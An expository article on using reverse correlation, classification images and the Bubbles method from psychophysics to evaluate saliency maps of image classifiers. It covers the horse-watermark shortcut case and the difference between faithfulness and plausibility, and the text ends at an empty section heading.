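# Reverse correlation from vision science as a check on machine saliency maps

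## What saliency maps claim and why people are used to check them

A saliency map, or attribution map, assigns each pixel or region of an image a contribution to a computer vision model's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the photograph, brightest where the assigned contribution is largest. Reverse correlation is an older technique from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to perception and judgment. An experimenter changes a stimulus at random over many trials, records the responses, and works out which parts of the stimulus influenced them. When people respond to pictures, this also produces a map of importance, which researchers can compare with a model's map of the same picture.

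Some researchers make that comparison to learn whether machines see as people do. Others use the human map as the standard for judging whether the saliency map is right. The second use matters most where somebody has to act on the saliency map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred studies of explanation methods for software that reads tissue slides, where a heatmap may accompany a predicted cancer grade.

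### From a score to a map

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. It takes a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel (or three if the picture is in colour), and computes a score for each category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. For each new photograph, the network computed 1,000 scores, one per category.

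Their way of turning a score into a map is still the simplest. Suppose the classifier were linear, so that the score for category $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image, $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is a constant. The size of a weight then directly measures how much its pixel matters, and the weights are the same for every image. In a deep network they are not, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. Close to one particular photograph $I_0$, though, a linear formula approximates the network well enough, and its weights are the derivatives of the score:

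$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient map shows the largest absolute value of this derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most.

That is a narrower statement than "the pixels the network used". Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the score itself among the pixels so that the shares add up to it, on a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. LRP put the relevance on the ball. The gradient map peaked beside the ball, at the places where a ball would have changed the network's estimate most steeply. Neither map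 is wrong, because they measure different things. Users' questions also differ, and according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) the field has no consensus on what the maps are for. For example, "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" need different maps.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to fall on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects in a public competition. The method's five guesses missed the correct box for 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object locations. This was a decent result for a network trained only on labels. But it is an incomplete test of the map, because a map scores well for landing on the object whether or not the network relied on the object.

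### Two meanings of saliency

The term "saliency map" comes from the study of human attention. *See, Attend and Brake* (2020) traces it to Koch and Ullman and to a later model by Itti and colleagues, which merged visual features such as colour into one map of conspicuousness and then selected locations from most to least conspicuous. Many researchers still use the term this way. *Influence of Image Classification Accuracy on Saliency Map Estimation* (2018), for example, defines a saliency map as the probability density of human gaze over an image.

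A gaze map of this kind predicts where people will look, so an eye tracker can show it to be wrong. As *A Compact Deep Architecture for Real-time Saliency Prediction* (2020) describes, researchers record where several viewers' eyes come to rest, pool the points and treat the resulting density as the ground truth. The viewers are mostly looking freely, with no task. A classifier's saliency map is a claim about the model, not about where people look, and no measuring instrument can settle whether it is right.

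### The missing answer key

Even with access to every weight in a trained network, nobody has a list of the image regions it relies on. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, call such a list ill-defined for real photographs. If one species of bird always appears in front of trees, an outline of the bird can't be used as the correct answer, because the network may have learned to recognize the trees. They instead made artificial pictures by pasting small geometric shapes onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and drew the backgrounds for all six categories from the same pool. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes' own pixels. No one can control the backgrounds this way in chest X-rays or holiday photos.

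For real images, researchers therefore fall back on indirect checks. A common one is to hide the regions a map marks as important and see whether the model's score drops. The same problem arises with language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the available checks rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

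The other fallback is to check the maps against people. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) treats eye-tracking records as "ground truth" for the saliency maps of three families of network, on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and emotional faces. *There is More to Attention* (2025) goes further and argues that a match with human perception should take precedence over other criteria, since the maps exist for humans to interpret. A map does have to be readable to be useful, but a readable map can still be wrong about the model, as a well-known case involving horses shows.

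### The horse and the watermark

Researchers long used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labeled for twenty kinds of object, as a public test. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues put the share at about a fifth, with the watermark at the bottom or bottom left. Nobody noticed the watermarks for almost a decade.

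Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) discovered this when they drew LRP maps for two classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers*. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small descriptions of local texture and edges in one long list of numbers, then computes a weighted sum of those numbers. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. In the maps, however, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the corner with the watermark.

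Editing the pictures provided the decisive evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the watermark out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled it a horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labeled that picture a horse. By contrast, removing the watermark hardly changed the network's output.

The editing is needed because a bright watermark on a map does little by itself to show that the network used the watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set did learn to use the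 watermark. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it stopped being informative. Yet all five attribution methods in the study, including two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance whichever set the network had been trained on. Across the informative and uninformative conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 61 to 70% of the variation in that importance, while the set the network was trained on accounted for only 2 or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

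The plain gradient was not among the five methods, and the PASCAL comparison does not quite fit the pattern because the deep network's map did not respond to the watermark. The effect may depend on the mark, the network or the method. Still, it changes how far a map can be trusted on its own. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the horse watermark for another deep network, VGG16, and takes this as confirmation that the network had learned the shortcut. Given the cat and dog experiment, that conclusion also needs a test with an edited photograph.

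### Faithfulness and plausibility

Three statements are easy to run together when looking at the Fisher vector classifier's map:

- The map reports what the classifier uses. This is true here, and the edited pictures are the reason to believe it.
- The classifier uses what people use. This is false, as nobody recognises a horse by its copyright notice.
- People find the map convincing. Many would not. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a parallel case, a tumour detector that has learned to look for a small cross printed on the X-rays: a user who expects to see the tumour highlighted will mark down the map that correctly highlights the cross.

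If a faulty method highlighted the horse for the same classifier, its map would match human maps well and persuade most viewers, but it would be wrong because this classifier does not rely on the horse. For a classifier that does rely on the horse, the faulty method and a sound one would produce the same map, so comparing their maps with human maps could not distinguish the two methods. A model can also use different parts of an image than people do without any defect in the data. *GLIMPSE* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers correctly using the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players.

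The usual names for the two qualities of a map come from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces humans. A saliency map marks places and cannot describe a reasoning process, so its faithfulness can only mean how accurately it shows what the model's output depends on. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, makes the related complaint that such maps show where a model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. Fel also reports that in tests with users, the maps were good enough to expose biases in simple cases but helped little in complex ones. The watermark is a simple case because anyone can see what is in the highlighted corner.

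A saliency map is plausible to the extent that it matches what people find relevant or convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists two common ways to measure plausibility: asking people for their opinion, and computing how closely the map resembles highlights that people have drawn. A correlation between a saliency map and a human map is therefore a plausibility score, even if a paper calls it something else. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Whether a good match could still count as indirect evidence is partly an empirical question. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge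 to trust a prediction of reoffending. Innani and colleagues separate the same two questions for pathology: whether covering the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and whether the highlighted tissue makes sense to a pathologist. They want both answers before a clinic trusts a tool.

### Finding out what people use

Cutting out the watermark and watching the answer change is a small experiment on a classifier. Psychophysicists run similar experiments on people, but make the changes at random. Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, trace the method to Ahumada and Lovell, who studied listeners trying to detect a tone in noise. On each trial, the participant gets one of two signals with new random noise added and says which it was, and the experimenter stores the answer with that exact noise. The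 experimenter then averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other, which shows where the noise influenced the participant's decisions. For example, if participants tend to answer "horse" when the noise happens to brighten the area around the ears, the ears matter to that decision.

The experimenter does not need to guess beforehand which features to test. *Pursuit tracks chase* illustrates this with an alien device of unknown purpose. Researchers could try one candidate pattern after another, or they could feed the device random noise and inspect what came just before a strong response. The participant only has to give an answer on each trial, not explain it, so the same procedure works for a person or a network, and "observer" means either.

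This differs from asking people what they look at or tracking their eyes. Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the 'Spotlight' Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, started from an earlier finding that Western viewers mostly fixate the eyes of a face they are trying to recognise, while East Asian viewers fixate the nose and do equally well. The researchers showed faces to thirty people from each group through a window that followed the viewer's gaze and hid the rest. When the window was too small to show the eyes or mouth to someone looking at the nose, the East Asian viewers moved to the eyes, as the Western viewers did. When it was wide enough to show both from the nose, they went back to the nose. A narrow window forces an unnatural way of looking, so applying the result to everyday vision is an inference, but the return to the nose fits the idea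 that these viewers had been taking in the eyes with their peripheral vision. An eye-tracking map would mark the nose as the important region for them. A saliency map that peaked on the eyes would score badly against it, even if the model relied on the same features those viewers needed.

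## Classification images: averaging noise to find what sways an observer

Psychophysicists in the 1960s usually averaged a person's performance over hundreds of trials, which discards what was specific to each trial. David Green predicted in 1964 that the field would study single trials, and Ahumada and Lovell did so in 1971 with their tone-in-noise task. They used multiple regression to estimate how much the noise energy at each frequency contributed to the answer "tone", as Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025) recount in *FastACI*. A 1975 study divided the noise by time as well as frequency.

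The tone's own frequency had the largest weight, as expected. The frequencies above and below it had negative weights, as did the moment just before the tone, meaning that extra energy there made listeners less likely to report a tone. An ideal detector of a known tone in this kind of noise would give those regions no weight, because they contain none of the tone. The listeners seem to have judged whether something stood out from its surroundings.

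Physiologists were already doing something similar with single neurons. To map a neuron's receptive field, the region and pattern of light that makes it fire, they presented random noise and looked for what the noise had in common before strong responses, as *Pursuit tracks chase* describes. SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* describes the psychophysical version as the same technique with a person's response in place of the firing rate. A key press depends on everything that happens between eye and finger, so the resulting map reflects that whole process and can't be attributed to any one stage of vision.

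### A trial, step by step

Ahumada applied the method to vision in 1996 with a vernier task, in which a person judges whether two lines are aligned or slightly offset. On each trial the computer picks either the aligned or the offset picture and adds a new random number to the brightness of every pixel. It draws each number independently from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero, which makes the noise "white". The person presses a key for "offset" or "aligned", and the computer records which picture it showed, which key the person pressed and the exact noise.

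Experimenters must keep a record of the noise, but the established programs for listening experiments typically generate it on the fly and don't track it. Osses and colleagues wrote their software partly for this reason. The noise must also be strong enough to cause mistakes, because if the person always answers correctly, the noise has no influence to measure.

After many trials the experimenter has four piles of noise fields, one for each combination of picture and response. Call the offset picture $X$ and the aligned one $Y$, and write $\bar N_{XY}$ for the average noise on trials where the picture was $X$ and the response was $Y$. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, give the classification image as:

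$$C = (\bar N_{XX} + \bar N_{YX}) - (\bar N_{XY} + \bar N_{YY})$$

A classification image is the average noise when the person answered $X$ minus the average noise when the person answered $Y$, computed separately for each picture and added up. The pictures are kept separate because errors are unusually informative. If the person was shown an offset and answered "aligned", the noise probably masked the offset, so the average noise on such trials is further from zero than on correct ones. Errors are also rarer, which makes their average less precise. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) lists optimal weighting of the averages among the method's later improvements.

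### Why the average recovers the template

The simplest account of the person in this experiment is a linear observer. It has a template $T$, with one weight $T_i$ for each pixel. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, and adds internal noise $Z$, a random number that stands for everything variable inside the observer:

$$s = \sum_i T_i\,(I_i + N_i) + Z$$

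Here $I_i$ is the picture and $N_i$ the added noise at pixel $i$. The observer answers $X$ if the decision variable $s$ reaches a criterion $a$, and $Y$ otherwise. An observer with a low criterion tends to say "offset" when in doubt.

For such an observer in Gaussian white noise, the expected classification image is the template multiplied by a positive constant, $E[C] = kT$. The noise on each trial can be split into a multiple of the template and a remainder. The remainder has a weighted sum of zero, so it cannot affect the decision. In Gaussian white noise, the two parts are also statistically independent, so the remainder is independent of the response and averages out to zero in every pile. This leaves a multiple of the template, positive for $X$ responses and negative for $Y$ responses. The criterion, the internal noise and the strength of the picture change $k$ but not the pattern.

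An observer's template need not be a good one. The ideal template, meaning the best possible weights for telling two known pictures apart in white noise, is the difference between the pictures. In a vernier task, a line that never moves is the same in both pictures, so it gets no weight. Yet a person may need that line to judge where the other one is, as Murray and Gold observe. In experiments with illusory squares, people used parts of the picture between the corners, where the ideal template is blank.

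### Three pixels

Suppose an observer with no internal noise views three pixels, using the template $(2, 1, 0)$ and a criterion of zero. On each trial it sees only noise, with a variance of 1 at each pixel, and answers "yes" or "no". If the noise on one trial is $(0.5, -0.8, 1.9)$, the weighted sum is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 + 0 = 0.2$. This is above the criterion, so the observer answers "yes". The third pixel is by far the brightest but has no effect because its weight is zero.

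With no picture to separate by, the classification image is just the average noise for "yes" minus the average for "no". Its expected value is:

$$E[C] = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{T}{\sqrt{\lVert T\rVert^2 + \sigma_Z^2}}$$

$\lVert T\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, here $4 + 1 + 0 = 5$, and $\sigma_Z$ is the standard deviation of the internal noise. The factor in front is about 1.60. Without internal noise, the result is about $(1.43, 0.71, 0)$. As in the template, the first pixel's value is twice the second's, and the third's is zero.

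Internal noise with a standard deviation of 2 would make the observer's answers depend partly on something the experimenter cannot see. On the trial above, an internal noise value of $-0.6$ would have turned the "yes" into a "no". The expected map shrinks to about $(1.06, 0.53, 0)$, but the two-to-one ratio is unchanged. An unreliable observer therefore has a fainter map than a reliable one with the same template, and anyone comparing the raw brightness of two people's maps could mistake unreliability for a difference in what they use.

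The averages also fluctuate by chance. With $n$ trials split evenly between the two answers, the standard error of the difference at a pixel is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 trials that is 0.2, so the difference at the third pixel could easily be 0.2 or $-0.2$ even though the observer ignores it. With the internal noise in this example, the experimenter needs 1.8 times as many trials to get as clear an image as without it.

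### The price in trials

A picture has thousands of pixels, so it takes many more trials than three pixels do. Suppose a linear observer without internal noise spreads its weight evenly over $P$ pixels. The expected value at each pixel is then $1.60/\sqrt{P}$, which equals its standard error only after about $1.57P$ trials. For a small picture of 64 by 64 pixels, that is about 6,400 trials, and internal noise that contributes as much to the decision as the external noise doubles the number. A concentrated template is easier to find. If the observer spreads its weight over only 100 of those pixels, 1,000 trials put each of them about two and a half standard errors from zero.

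This arithmetic roughly matches practice. *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026) puts the usual requirement at 5,000 to 10,000 trials. At the 1,200 to 1,500 trials an hour in Murray and Gold's sessions, one map takes about three to eight hours of a person's time.

Duwell and Greenberg's conference report describes a way to reduce the number of trials needed by matching the noise to the spatial frequencies of the pictures. White noise has equal energy at every spatial frequency, from broad gradations to the finest grain, and much of it is irrelevant to a task about large shapes. Observers judged whether two rectangles, sometimes partly hidden, were rotated 45 degrees left or right. Eight people did a version in which the rectangles differed in brightness, and seven did one in which a thin boundary surrounded one of them. Fewer than 1,000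 trials with tailored noise gave interpretable maps, while even all 3,750 trials with white noise did not. The maps also differed sensibly between tasks, with whole objects standing out in the brightness version and mainly the hidden regions in the boundary version.

Even a readable map can be distorted if the noise is correlated between pixels. If the noise in the three-pixel example has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends, the average noise becomes proportional to $(2.5, 2, 1)$. The third pixel looks important only because it tends to be bright when the other two are. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the standard correction, which multiplies each noise field by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix before averaging. For a linear observer, this restores $(2, 1, 0)$. The correction cannot restore detail at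 frequencies missing from the noise, and it magnifies chance fluctuations where the noise was weak.

How researchers score a map also matters. In the simulations in *Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments Depends on the Base Image*, which ran 1,000 to 10,000 trials, noise did better when its features matched the picture. One of the measures was the map's correlation with the picture itself. If an observer uses only a corner of the picture, even a perfect map should score badly on that measure. The simulations also measured correlation with a reference map from 20,000 trials, which is the better test.

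Experimenters can also improve efficiency without changing the type of noise. Any finite batch of random images contains small chance correlations, which blur the estimate in the same way as correlations built into the noise. According to *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, removing them before observers see the images improved efficiency by more than 85% in simulation.

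Researchers can also get more out of the trials they have by fitting a logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. The regression models the probability of answering $X$ as an S-shaped function of the weighted sum of the noise, and the weights are the estimated template. It handles the picture, the observer's bias and correlated noise in one model, and it lets the researcher add assumptions. A smoothness prior penalises weights that differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, which effectively reduces the number of weights to estimate. If each 4-by-4 block in the small picture above shares one weight, 256 unknowns remain instead of 4,096, and the break-even point falls to about 400 trials. A sparse (L1) penalty favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero. *Sparse regularized regression identifies behaviorally-relevant stimulus features from psychophysical data* tested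 this penalty on simulated answers to a tone-in-noise task in which many features varied together. The sparse regression identified the right cues where ordinary correlation and regression failed.

These assumptions partly substitute for data, so they can distort the estimate when they are wrong. A smoothness prior will blur a template that alternates between neighbouring pixels, and a sparsity penalty will thin out a broad one. A comparison between a person's map and a network's is therefore fair only if both were computed with the same estimator.

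Face researchers often use a different shortcut, which is to add the noise to a blurred face. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* reports that this reduces the number of trials needed per person from thousands to several hundred. But if the researcher then displays the average noise added to the blurred face, the result will look like a face even if every response was random.

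### Telling a map from an accident

People are good at seeing shapes in noise, so a map that looks meaningful needs a statistical test. The simplest test divides each pixel's value by its standard error and compares the result with a threshold. In an image of 480 by 480 pixels, about 11,520 pixels would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so the threshold must be much stricter. Another method, which avoids formulas, is to shuffle the responses so that each noise field gets the answer from some other trial, then recompute the map, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the shuffled maps shows how much variation chance alone produces with those noise fields.

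Shuffling also gives a measure of how much signal the map holds as a whole. The squared pixel values are summed, and the total is compared with the totals from shuffled maps. For the evenly weighted 4,096-pixel observer after 1,000 trials, each pixel's expected value is only 0.4 of its standard error, so hardly any single pixel would pass a test, but the sum of squares should lie about seven standard deviations above chance. The map clearly contains signal, but its individual pixels are too noisy to show which ones matter. Before interpreting a low agreement score between two maps, one would want to know that neither has this problem.

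### Faces and letters in pure noise

In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) tested many people on few trials each. They made 480 images of randomly placed dark blobs in three sizes and showed the same 480 to hundreds of students. None of these images contained a face or a letter. To make participants expect one, the researchers began with 40 trials in which half of the images contained an easily visible target in the centre, followed by 40 harder trials and then 40 of pure noise. They told participants that the task would get difficult and that about half of their answers should be "present".

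The researchers started with 699 students and excluded those who missed most of the easy targets or reported fewer than five targets in the main part, which left 562. These participants reported a face or letter in roughly 40% of the images. For each image, the researchers calculated the proportion of participants who reported a target, and they correlated this proportion with the brightness of each pixel. They compared the result with 5,000 shuffled versions.

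Dark patches in the centre clearly led people to report a letter. For faces, the map differed reliably from chance, but its dark patches were scattered, skewed to the left and had no obvious structure. A third group also looked for faces, with a face-sized oval drawn on every image. Their map had dark regions roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be.

Because the researchers pooled answers across students, each student had to give only 480 quick answers. Earlier noise-only work by Gosselin and Schyns, as Rieth and colleagues describe it, relied on a few dedicated observers who came back for several sessions. Using many students also let the researchers draw a conclusion about people in general, since they could compute a weak map for each person and test whether a feature recurred across them. The lean to the left for faces was statistically significant in that test, narrowly without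 the oval ($p = 0.042$) and more clearly with it ($p = 0.009$).

Adding participants measures the response to each of the same 480 images more precisely, but it doesn't remove any accidental pattern in them. To guard against this, Rieth and colleagues showed half of the participants the images upside down. For faces, people relied more on the left side in both orientations. For letters, they relied more on the right side in one orientation and on the left in the other, so that asymmetry came from the images, not from how people look for letters.

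Pooling also hides differences between people. Suppose one person has the template $(2, 1, 0)$ and another has the same template shifted one pixel to the right, $(0, 2, 1)$. Their combined map is proportional to $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$, which matches neither template. A single person who switches between the two positions from trial to trial produces the same map. The scattered face map may therefore come from students who each expected faces in their own favourite place, or from students who all saw faces wherever the blobs suggested one. Rieth and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between the two. The oval presumably helped because it showed everybody where the face should be.

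### When the observer searches

If an observer might find the target in any of several places, it is no longer linear, because no single set of weights describes its responses. The classification image is then a blurred version of the template in mild cases and may show no trace of it in severe ones.

An observer's expected classification image can be blank even when the external noise determines every answer. Suppose the pixels form a ring, and an observer with no internal noise answers "yes" whenever any pixel is sufficiently brighter than the one immediately to its right. This rule treats every position alike, so the expected classification image must have the same value at every pixel. That value must be zero, because making the whole ring brighter or darker changes none of the contrasts. Someone who pressed keys at random would also have an expected classification image of zero.

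Human vision shows a milder version of this even in the task that Ahumada chose. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada reanalysed data on aligned and offset lines to check how well the estimated templates predicted people's answers. They could reject the linear model, even with weights fitted to each person separately. They then tried a smaller template that could slide. Their model computed the weighted sum at each position, gave more weight to positions near the centre, and took the largest result. For two observers, the model agreed best with their answers when the template could slide about one arc minute (a sixtieth of a degree) either way. Barth and colleagues shrank the template as they let it slide further, so that the total blur stayed constant. A broad fixed template and a narrow sliding one can produce much the same classification image, so they had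 to use predictions of the answers to choose between them.

The type of noise matters more when the observer is nonlinear. According to *Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* (2025), estimates are trustworthy when the observer matches stimuli to a template and the noise is radially symmetric, as Gaussian white noise is. If either condition fails, the estimates can become too distorted to interpret. The covariance correction for structured noise does not reliably prevent this, because it is guaranteed to be unbiased only for a linear observer. Tailored noise therefore calls for some caution, since it gives up radial symmetry to reduce the number of trials.

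Murray, Bennett and Sekuler's *Classification images predict absolute efficiency* offers a way to check the linear model as a whole. Efficiency compares a person's performance with the best possible performance on the same noisy stimuli. A linear observer falls short of the best because its template differs from the ideal one or because internal noise corrupts its decisions. The shape of the classification image reflects the template mismatch and its overall size reflects the internal noise, so the image is enough to predict efficiency. If a person does much better than predicted, they must be using something the image doesn't capture.

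Experimenters can sometimes remove uncertainty about position by showing a visible frame, such as the oval, that tells the observer where to look. Tjan and Nandy developed another solution, the "clamped signal", in which they put a real target at a known place and analysed the noise on trials where the observer got it wrong. A reasonably strong target draws the observer's search to its position. If the observer still misses it, the noise there probably cancelled it, and the average of that noise is a negative of the template, with much less blur. In the ring, this means adding a bright and dark pair at a fixed spot and collecting the trials on which the observer still answers "no". On average, the noise on those trials darkens the bright pixel and brightens the dark one. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* reports that the approach worked well in various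 detection and discrimination tasks. It needs a target, so it could not have helped with the scattered faces in an experiment that had none.

When there is no target, researchers can average products of pixels instead of single pixels. In the ring, neighbouring pixels have opposite signs more often on "yes" trials than on "no" trials, wherever the contrast occurs, so a map of these products shows the rule that cancels out in the ordinary average. Murray lists such second-order kernels, along with principal component analysis, among the methods for nonlinear observers. But the small picture with 4,096 pixels has about 8.4 million pairs, each with its own sampling error, so in practice an experimenter has to decide beforehand which pairs to examine. This gives up some of the freedom from prior guesses that made random noise attractive.

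## Bubbles: finding which parts of an image help people answer correctly

A classification image shows everything that sways an observer's answers, including parts of the picture that mislead them. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a way to find only what people need to see to answer correctly. Gosselin and Schyns wanted a single method that would show which information people use for different judgments of the same picture, such as naming a face or deciding whether it is male or female. Instead of adding noise to the picture, the experimenter covers it with a grey mask and opens holes in the mask at random places. After many trials, the regions that tended to be visible when people answered correctly are the ones that helped.

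### A face seen through holes

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used the method on photographs of five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Forty-five students first learned the ten faces until they could identify all of them twice in a row. One third of the students then named the faces, another third judged whether each was male or female, and the rest judged whether it had an expression.

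On each trial the computer split a face into six bands of spatial frequency, from the finest detail to the broadest shading. It left the coarsest band visible as a background, because an earlier study had found that this band carried no information about identity. It covered each of the other five with a separate mask that had holes in it. The holes were Gaussian, clear in the middle and gradually fading out. They were wider in the coarser bands, so the computer used more holes in the finer bands to reveal the same area. It then added the bands together, and the student saw a scatter of patches, some sharp and some blurred.

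The number of holes needs constant adjustment. With too many, people always answer correctly, and with too few, they can only guess. Either way, success doesn't depend on where the holes fall. Bonnar and colleagues varied the number to keep each student at about 75% correct.

To make the map, the experimenter adds up the masks from all the correct trials and divides by the sum of the masks from all trials:

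$$B = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}} W}{\sum_{\text{all}} W}$$

$W$ is the mask on one trial, with a value of 1 at the centre of a hole and 0 where the picture is hidden. The division is pixel by pixel. If holes exposed the left eye on 200 trials and the student was right on 180 of them, the left eye gets a value of 0.9. If every region were equally useful, all the values would be close to 0.75. Bonnar and colleagues made one map per band, using only the last 500 of each student's 1,000 trials, and kept the regions that were reliably above average.

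Students needed 33 holes on average to name a face, 20 to judge its gender and 15 to judge its expression. Guessing explains some of that difference, since a blind guess is right half the time for gender but one time in ten for the ten names. The maps also differed, mostly in the finest band, where students used the eyes, mouth and chin to name a face, only the eye on the left of the picture to judge gender, and the mouth to judge expression. Students relied most on detail of 11 to 22 cycles per face for naming and on detail about twice as coarse for expression, which fits earlier findings that people can still detect a smile from far away.

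Bonnar and colleagues also ran the experiment on a computer program that compared the visible patches with stored pictures and chose the best match. Its maps only partly resembled the students', so the students were not simply using whatever differed most between the photographs. The three human maps came from the same twenty photographs, so a map of the regions that matter to people is specific to a task. The human map for naming a face would be the wrong standard for a model that judges expressions.

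### What the map recovers from a linear observer

Gosselin and Schyns had not worked out how a bubbles image relates to any explicit model of an observer. Murray and Gold did this for the linear observer, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. When the observer sees a picture $I$ through a mask $W$, the decision variable becomes:

$$s = \sum_i T_i\,I_i\,W_i + Z$$

Apart from the internal noise $Z$, only the mask varies at random from trial to trial. The observer therefore behaves like someone who looks at patterns of holes with the template $T_i I_i$. When the picture is $X$, a high total gives the correct answer, so correct trials tend to have holes where $T_i I_{X,i}$ is high. When the picture is $Y$, a low total is correct, and correct trials tend to have holes where $T_i I_{Y,i}$ is low. Combining the two leaves the template multiplied by the difference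 between the pictures, which is the ideal template. Murray and Gold's full result is:

$$E[B] = u + v\;\,b * b * \big(T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, $b$ is the shape of one hole, and $*$ stands for blurring. The constants $u$ and $v$ depend on factors such as accuracy and internal noise. The result applies to an unbiased observer, who gives both answers equally often, provided that the decision variable varies equally for both pictures and no single pixel has much influence.

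Suppose the observer's template is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the ideal template is $(1, 0, 1)$. With holes the size of one pixel there is no blur, and the bubbles image is a constant plus a multiple of $(2, 0, 0)$. The second entry is zero even though the observer uses that pixel, because the pixel has the same brightness in both pictures. Exposing it pushes the observer towards the same answer every time, which helps with one picture as much as it hurts with the other. The third entry is zero because the observer gives that pixel no weight, although it would help to tell the pictures apart. If the observer weighted the third pixel the wrong way round, at $-1$, the product would be $(2, 0, -1)$, and exposing that pixel would lower accuracy.

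Because holes are wider than a pixel, they blur the map twice. The observer's success depends on everything near the hole's centre, and the map then attributes that success to the whole hole. Suppose each hole shows its central pixel fully and the pixel on either side at half strength, and that holes can also fall just beyond the edge of the strip. The product $(2, 0, 0)$ then becomes $(3, 2, 0.5)$. The second pixel now looks important, but only because it is next to the first. Researchers had noticed that Bubbles seemed to need fewer trials than added noise, and Murray and Gold suspect that this is only because its map is blurrier. Added noise with its fine detail removed might need just as few trials.

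A classification image of the same observer would recover $(2, 1, 0)$. The experimenter knows the ideal template and the shape of the holes, and so can calculate the bubbles image from the classification image. The calculation doesn't work in reverse, because observers with the templates $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, -5, 0)$ have the same bubbles image. For a linear observer, then, added noise gives all the information that holes do, and more.

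Murray and Gold accept that, despite this loss, a bubbles image is adequate for someone who only wants to know which regions help people answer correctly. It is a less obvious match for a network's gradient map, which marks any pixel that changes the score, whether in the right direction or the wrong one.

Gosselin and Schyns described the same relationship in words. They called the information in the observer's template "represented", the information the pictures objectively offer "available", and the information a bubbles image shows "potent", and they proposed that potent information is the overlap of the other two. Murray and Gold's equation makes this precise for linear observers, but it also suggests where the rule fails. If people in the vernier task need the unmoving line as a landmark, they would do better on trials that expose it, and the bubbles image would show the line as potent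 information even though it was never available.

### Fat and thin squares

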